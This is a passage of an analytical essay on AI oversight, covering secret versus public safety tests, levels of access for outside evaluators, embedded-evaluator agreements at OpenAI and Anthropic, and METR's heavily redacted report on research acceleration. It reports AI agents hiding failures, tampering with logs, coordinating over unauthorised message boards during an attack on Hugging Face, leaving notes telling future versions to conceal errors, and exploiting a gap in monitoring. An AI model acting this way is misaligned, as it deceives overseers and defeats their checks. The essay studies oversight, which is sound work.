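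He sees no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. The White House could announce that it tests whether a model enables an ordinary criminal to attack industrial equipment, and that it advises against releasing any model that does, without naming the equipment or publishing the test. In Thompson's terms, the test would be a first-order secret under a public rule. If the rule is also secret, a developer can announce that its model passed, but outsiders can't tell whether the test was hard or covered the danger they care about.

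Hidden criteria can also hurt developers. Londoño argues that the public may suspect favouritism when the government approves a model or acts against one, as it did with export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A company not invited to take part cannot tell what standard its rivals are meeting.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is public, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump nevertheless called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

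Those terms leave out most of what the Illinois law specifies about audits. They do not specify which records the auditor may read, what standard it applies, who receives its report, how much the company may redact or when the public sees anything. They also do not specify what happens after a bad finding. A company could hire an auditor who reads only its written policies and reports privately to the board, and still claim to have kept its promise.

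## What outside evaluators may see

A developer can show its secrets to a few independent experts without publishing them, and the experts can then report their conclusions publicly. The White House accord promises an external auditor of roughly this kind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to doubt a company that checks its own work. Companies in other industries already show sensitive information to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under strict terms.

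Outside evaluation only helps if the evaluators see enough. One evaluator might question a model for a week while another reads its training records for a month. If both report that they found no serious problem, a reader can't tell from that how much either could have found.

### From queries to employee-like access

The invented model in the tester's emails deleted the record of a failed task in 6 of 200 runs. An evaluator who can only send queries to the finished model might still catch this. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no deletions is about 54% in 20 runs (0.97²⁰) but only about 5% in 100. Queries can therefore show what a model can do and how it usually behaves in a test. They are much less useful if the model recognises the test and behaves better during it, because more runs will only produce more good behaviour.

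Training records can show where the behaviour came from. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. An evaluator who can query them may find that the early copies never delete anything and that the deletions begin after one stage. The records of that stage contain the model's attempts at each task, its written reasoning and its rewards, and they may show that it scored better when it hid its failures. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports a similar point from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being shut down. He explained that outsiders need such data to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a shutdown test.

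An evaluator who can also read the company's code and the logs of its monitoring software can investigate what the model does in real work and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

With employee-like access, evaluators can look around the company much as its own researchers do, reading internal messages and talking to whoever seems useful. An engineer might mention over lunch that her team saw the same deletions in an older model and that nobody followed up. Evaluators wouldn't have requested a record of that because they didn't know about it. Employee-like access therefore gives them the best chance of finding a deep secret. At the other levels, evaluators mostly see what they thought to ask for or what the developer chose to offer.

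### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, developers usually brought in outside evaluators after training, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in a post listed among its *All Science Papers* that tests at this stage will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo wants outsiders to assess the training run too, including the checkpoints, rewards, data and how the developer responded to warning signs. According to TecnoAndroid, many researchers, including Apollo's, think that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face.

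The facts of that attack support much of this argument. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so a pre-release test would never have covered it. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the attackers began to organise (METR, *Updates*). An evaluator who tests one agent at a time can't see what hundreds of them will do once they find a way to exchange messages.

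Training records might have given some warning. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes another published OpenAI finding, that Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

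But OpenAI's own staff already had access to the company's training records, and the attack happened anyway. An outsider would have had to notice the message boards, understand why they mattered and persuade somebody to stop the runs. Embedded evaluators would plausibly have done so, since looking for trouble would have been their whole job, but nobody has shown it.

### How much an audit can assure

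Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much they had to take on trust, and propose four AI Assurance Levels for doing so. At the lower levels, an auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 corresponds to best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole company, including its internal use of models. They think the leading developers should reach Level 2 soon.

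Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any company deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign that they weren't, but could not be certain. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the evidence by making the log show one command while it ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. Still, an honest company could hand over a false record because its own model had altered it, so a complete set of logs is no longer quite enough.

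Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to expire when one of those assumptions stops being true. A finding that a model is safe to use internally, for example, might expire on the day the company connects the model to the software that trains its successor.

Staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce co-wrote the proposal, and all three evaluators would get more work if companies adopted it. They also know better than most people what developers refuse to show, so their interest is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

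### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their seven questions covered matters such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had publicly proposed the day before. OpenAI asked for the other, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

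The agreement ruled out several questions an overseer would want to ask. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company was investigating itself.

They expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises and ended up spending six:

- **29–31 July:** They worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in.
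- **5–6 August:** They came back to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments.
- **15–16 August:** OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. A simple search had picked out every run that mentioned the agents' main message board.

Until they saw the last set, the investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually a chief organiser that had sent hundreds of assignments to the others. If the inquiry had ended after two days, the investigators might have published their mistake.

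OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back and giving them more data after they wrote in their drafts that the data were incomplete. But it didn't have to do this, and it never let them query the research model behind most of the attack, which it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers as well.

Access to records is worth much less when the evaluator has no time to read them. The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not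 rule out that it had misled them. They still thought they would have learned far less in the time without it.

METR depends on good relations with developers. In a footnote to their report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected their judgement calls as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and their candour is a reason to believe them, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed to be invited again.

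METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. An evaluator who could only query a model would have had little chance of finding it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

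### What Altman promised and what OpenAI signed

An embedded evaluator has staff working inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, data and people. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ a good deal, judging by Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

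| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would detect it | Relevant code, training data and records, checkpoints, selected internal models, some staff | Only the claims, models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; later, the company's monitoring | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One run; the scope of the monitoring test was still under discussion |
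| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough; in 2027, how it uses them to decide on releases | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI must approve each of these beforehand |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |

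Apollo has published the most detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, testing four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert attempts to undermine the developer's control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo can investigate the first claim with training records and the second by running its own tests, but for the third it needs to know what models have been doing across the company.

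OpenAI may refuse to hand over information if doing so would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to refuse merely because the information is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to enforce. If the same log shows both a failed safety test and a new training method, OpenAI can withhold it to protect the method, and Apollo may be unable to tell whether embarrassment played a part. State officials have the same difficulty with trade secrets that developers redact from their safety frameworks.

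Apollo's team may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at the company approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to warn Apollo about her manager therefore can't do so without the company finding out. Such employees resemble Mills's anonymous sources and are unlikely to ask for permission.

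Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a special rule, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it on the employee's word alone. If an engineer says that her team dropped a test in March after a model failed it, Apollo must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the test logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is partly reasonable, because the engineer may be mistaken and OpenAI can later be held to account for a formal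 statement. But it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm facts that may embarrass it. When OpenAI declines, the public learns only that something is missing, though this at least makes it a shallow secret.

METR has more freedom. Within the one training run, it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it goes. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR said at the time that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

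### Whether the agreements keep the promise

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and, he thinks, chose credible partners. But he says they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's announcement linked them to the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge, which he reads as a sign that the company is retreating from it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (republished by WXPR) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

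OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said it was giving access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". According to UA.News, Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo still thinks a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access, including to records that a developer would prefer to hide.

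Ahmad and Von Arx are partly discussing different things. Ahmad is probably right that the assessors will see very sensitive material, and training records are more useful than Slack messages for questions such as whether training rewarded subversion. Von Arx is concerned with problems that nobody has yet listed. Assessors who see only agreed models, and talk only to approved staff about agreed claims, will have difficulty finding those problems, although finding them is one of OpenAI's stated aims.

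OpenAI's Slack must contain many messages that staff should be free to write in private. An evaluator could still search it for evidence and keep the rest confidential, as an investigator could with the tester's emails, but OpenAI has not tried this yet.

Critics grew more suspicious in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the agreements, he wrote that what Altman had said about employee-like access had turned out to be "just an awkward overpromise". WXPR reports OpenAI's defence of the new programme but not its reasons for the dismissals. The three may have begun to criticise the programme only because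 they had left. Their account is evidence of how some of the staff closest to the evaluations saw the promise, but it doesn't establish why they were dismissed.

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI was the first to act on the idea depends on what counts as acting. Anthropic made its pledge first, but TecnoAndroid judged that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act. METR's *Updates* records that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and reported several new vulnerabilities in March, six months before the pledge. METR later assessed Anthropic's acceleration. Both were temporary projects with a defined subject, as OpenAI's pilots are.

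### The fear of leaks

Developers worry that evaluators who work inside their companies could carry secrets to a rival, according to The Straits Times. An evaluator such as METR works with several competing developers at once, and a researcher who has seen how one company trains its models still has that knowledge when visiting the next.

During the summer exercise, OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. These measures make it hard to copy files, but they can't stop anyone from remembering an idea.

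METR takes its own precautions, sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use that name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its answers. New employees practise dealing with awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

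Some of the slips it warns about are subtle. An employee who says that METR has no access to one company's new model, but won't comment on another's, reveals that METR has access to the second. Betting on a public prediction market can also reveal what someone knows.

These measures also limit what the public learns. METR tells its staff to base any comment about a developer on public information. Outside official statements, for example, they should avoid saying that no company is close to doing a certain task, even though policymakers might find that very useful to know. Restricting a project to a few researchers also means fewer colleagues can challenge their conclusions. Apollo Research similarly shares sensitive information with as few people as practical.

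The precautions are not perfect either. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

A developer's fear of leaks justifies supervised devices, background checks and perhaps a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. It is a much weaker reason for the developer to choose which employees an evaluator meets. An evaluator who is already allowed to read the training code could help a rival more with that code than with an engineer's doubts about a safety test.

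### Who chooses and who pays

METR followed its usual policy and took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It relies on other funders, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo bars employees with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

Goodfire's independence is easier to question. Mowshowitz thinks its task looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly said no, which suggests it values its independence. Still, a company that might later want to sell itself to a developer has a reason not to offend that developer.

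But even an evaluator that takes no money needs permission for access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that it gave each assessor different terms. The magazine argues that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The footnote by Wijk and colleagues is the best evidence for this worry, because they had good reason to play it down.

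Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor in either direction. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A new nonprofit would supervise auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

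Although such a body could punish careless work, it would not help a careful auditor that a developer had stopped inviting. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator. A regulator could assign evaluators from an accredited list, and the developer could object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. An evaluator could then write a harsh report without losing work from the developer. But few organisations can do this work yet, and a regulator with a list of five would soon find that most of them had already worked with the company.

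## Publishing conclusions without the evidence

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not check this independent conclusion.

### How METR estimated the pace

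A small METR team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

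Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of a benchmark index designed by Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, had reported 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

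The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the result also depends on how the analyst builds the index. Suppose a new model solves 60 of 100 test tasks, and the previous one solved 40. A small improvement might have been enough if the 20 extra tasks are about equally hard, but the model must have improved much more if their difficulty varies widely. METR tried several such assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from other companies, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

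The benchmark evidence alone is therefore consistent with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of other evidence, some of which readers can't see.

Readers would find it even harder to check what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 10 points a year to 20, for example, AI would account for eight of the extra ten. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, so METR had to weigh these explanations itself.

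METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident about this and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. This may be the finding that matters most to a legislator deciding how urgently to act, but thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### What a reader can do with a verdict

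METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and some notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. In a hypothetical entry, METR might write that it had seen how much less computing power Anthropic now needs to reach a given score, and had found this important, but could not print the figure. A reader would know what kind of evidence was missing, but not whether the saving was 10% or 60%. METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

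Much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations, and readers who can't see it can't form their own view or compare it with what they know from elsewhere. METR said readers must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

How much readers learn from the verdict depends on how far they trust METR. Suppose two readers both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. Both think METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened. The first thinks METR would also report one 20% of the time if it had not happened, so after reading the report she should put the chance at 63%. The second suspects METR is easily alarmed and puts that figure at 60%, so he should move only to 36%. Without the evidence, they can argue about METR's reliability but not about what the evidence shows.

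They have some reason to side with the first reader. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so their conclusion did not simply confirm what they already believed. It also contradicted the public statement of a company whose cooperation METR needs. But an honest and careful team can misread unfamiliar data. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack misunderstood the name PHASEONE until OpenAI gave them more transcripts. If METR made a similar mistake with the redacted evidence, no outside reader could find it.

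Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, had objected to this kind of reliance six weeks before METR published. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She thinks people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement.

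A financial auditor can sign a one-page opinion without publishing the client's invoices because accountants agree on what counts as revenue, and another auditor would probably reach the same answer. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the acceleration of AI research. METR's own estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so other researchers need to examine the choice of method.

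Cotra asks for transparency of evidence, which means publishing enough evidence for readers to check a conclusion themselves. METR said its November report did not meet this standard.

### What meta-transparency adds

METR did obtain the right to say publicly what it could not see, what it could not publish and how that limits its conclusions. This right is often called meta-transparency, and Apollo has a similar one in its agreement with OpenAI.

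Meta-transparency lets readers tell a heavily redacted report from a lightly redacted one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies earlier in the year, also opened with a statement about redactions. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report explicitly noted. A reader who compares the two statements knows to be more careful with the November report. If METR had been barred from mentioning redactions, the two reports might have looked equally well supported, and the missing evidence would have been a deep secret.

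It also helps an overseer know what to ask for. An official who reads that METR relied on an unpublished measure of computing efficiency can ask Anthropic for that measure, which she might not otherwise have known existed.

An evaluator who sees a document both with and without redactions can help judge whether the company was right to remove evidence, which readers cannot tell just from knowing that evidence is missing. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might commit sabotage. Evaluators do not always assess redactions, however. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on evidence that was not public, METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

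An evaluator can sometimes publish much of its reasoning even when the company keeps the data private. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Readers could judge these objections without seeing the responses. The November report gives some reasoning of this kind, mostly about the benchmarks and much less about the redacted evidence.

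### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, and METR read both. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

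Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With these numbers, it is easier to see why METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, which was below two, but it left out the uncertainty. If the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, roughly the precision of METR's benchmark result, the chance that the true factor was above two would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce this chance, but the chance would still be much too large for a plain "not yet".

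The answer also depends on which paces are compared. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compared the recent pace with an earlier one. If the pace rose from 10 points a year to 20, and AI accounts for eight of the extra ten, Anthropic would have managed 12 points without that help, which gives a factor of 20/12, or about 1.7. But researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number. Reasonable people could therefore use the same data and arrive at a factor above or below two.

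The exact number matters because safety commitments can depend on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, uses thresholds for how much AI accelerates research. Suppose another company has promised to let outsiders review each training run once AI doubles the speed of its research, and suppose the speedup factor grows by 10% a month. If it starts at 1.97, it will reach 2 in about five days. If it starts at 1.3, it will take about four and a half months. The company could truthfully announce "not yet by a factor of 2" in both cases, but a regulator would need to prepare for the review immediately in the first case and could wait in the second.

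The company in this example also decides how to measure the factor, and it has an interest in the result. A manager who wants to delay the outside review can choose a method that gives 1.97 over an equally good one that gives 2.05. She doesn't have to lie, and nobody who sees only the announcement will know she had a choice. In California the choice could also have legal consequences, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

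In its review of the August report, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which it thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed. Cotra, who described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

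METR's review was less useful as an early warning because it appeared 16 weeks after 15 July. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express. In August, Anthropic could have shortened that delay by publishing the sentence about plausibly exceeding two. The sentence reveals no training method, and in November the company let METR publish an estimate of about two anyway. Rivals might have learned slightly sooner how fast Anthropic was moving, a real but small drawback.

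### The October talks over editorial control

METR could contradict Anthropic in public because Anthropic had no power to change METR's conclusions. In early October, it was not obvious that embedded evaluators would have the same freedom.

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Their stated worry was trade secrets. The parties also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. By 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's position had begun to change in its talks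 with some evaluators.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

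These answers are compatible with most of what the sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI denied only that it wanted approval rights over full texts. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Even without a veto, a company can influence how a report reads. METR and Redwood said they had used OpenAI's feedback to edit the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

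More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic was the first of the two companies to act on its September pledge, a month before OpenAI signed its first agreements.

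The company is creating three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third, currently METR | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

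Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and it can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. The acceleration assessment was a separate project that began before this arrangement, and Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from it. The new terms should therefore give readers more evidence, but how much more depends on how narrowly the permitted redactions are defined. A redaction limited to "information that would accelerate other developers" could still cover most of what Anthropic removed in November.

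### Testing McCandlish's defence

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the redactions a trade-off. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

The second reason, information hazard, is plausible for some of the evidence. Suppose METR had seen that most of the gain came from using AI to run a particular kind of training experiment overnight. A rival who read this could copy it within weeks. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, helping a rival catch up would increase the danger.

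Rivals have already learned part of this from the published conclusions, though. They know that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, which is encouraging for anyone deciding whether to invest in the same approach. The redactions can still protect the details of how Anthropic achieves the acceleration. McCandlish's argument is therefore stronger for methods than for evidence about the size of the effect, such as how a doubtful estimate becomes "not yet by a factor of 2".

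The commercial reason deserves more suspicion, because the company that benefits also decides what to remove. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what KSL said could be the largest offering ever. Rapid progress might please investors, or alarm them if it seemed likely to bring regulation. This gives the company a motive to manage what people learn, but doesn't show that it made any particular redaction for that reason.

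Both reasons are objections to publishing the evidence, but neither explains why only one outside team should read it. A second evaluator could have read the same material under the same duty of confidentiality and reached its own conclusion. If it had also arrived at about two, readers would no longer have had to depend on METR alone, while a figure of 1.4 would have shown them that the evidence was inconclusive. A second opinion is particularly useful when, as METR says, the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

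Letting a second team review the evidence would make a leak more likely, and few organisations have the skills to do it. Under Anthropic's tiers, a newcomer would also need the company's approval to publish, so readers could put little weight on its agreement with METR's conclusions. Anthropic could solve that by giving one more evaluator second-tier rights for this project. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company gives evaluators deep access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, including information about compute and training. The same reason would justify giving a second team access.

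A regulator could have read the evidence too, and unlike an evaluator it might have been able to act on it. California receives a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, but the summary may leave out whatever METR found most informative. Anthropic could have volunteered the rest to the state, or to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has handled non-public material from the company before. An official who kept the evidence secret would not be showing rivals how to make the same progress, though she might want the country's leading developer to go even faster. McCandlish did not say whether any official had seen the redacted material. METR can verify and judge but cannot act, which is the last of the five steps of oversight. If no official has seen the material, that step is left to regulators who must take METR's word.

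His defence also has no time limit. A method that would help a rival in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and the old figures would still help researchers check whether METR was right. McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, but he gave no date for a review.

He did promise, in the statement that ETV Bharat published in full, that Anthropic would release its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks". The analysis is to cover where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security measures. A company's report on itself cannot serve as the second opinion, and if it relies on the same redacted evidence, readers will have to take both conclusions on trust. The analysis could still clear up some of the confusion over the August report if Anthropic states which thresholds it thinks it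 has crossed, how it measured them and how close the other measurements came.

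## Checking a claim without revealing the secret

Readers of METR's November report had to trust the few people who had seen the evidence, because Anthropic would not publish it. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on another option that lets the owner of a secret prove one fact about it without revealing anything else. If a developer can prove a claim this way, the risk of exposing the secret is no longer a good reason to keep an overseer from checking the claim.

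### Sealing a result now and opening it later

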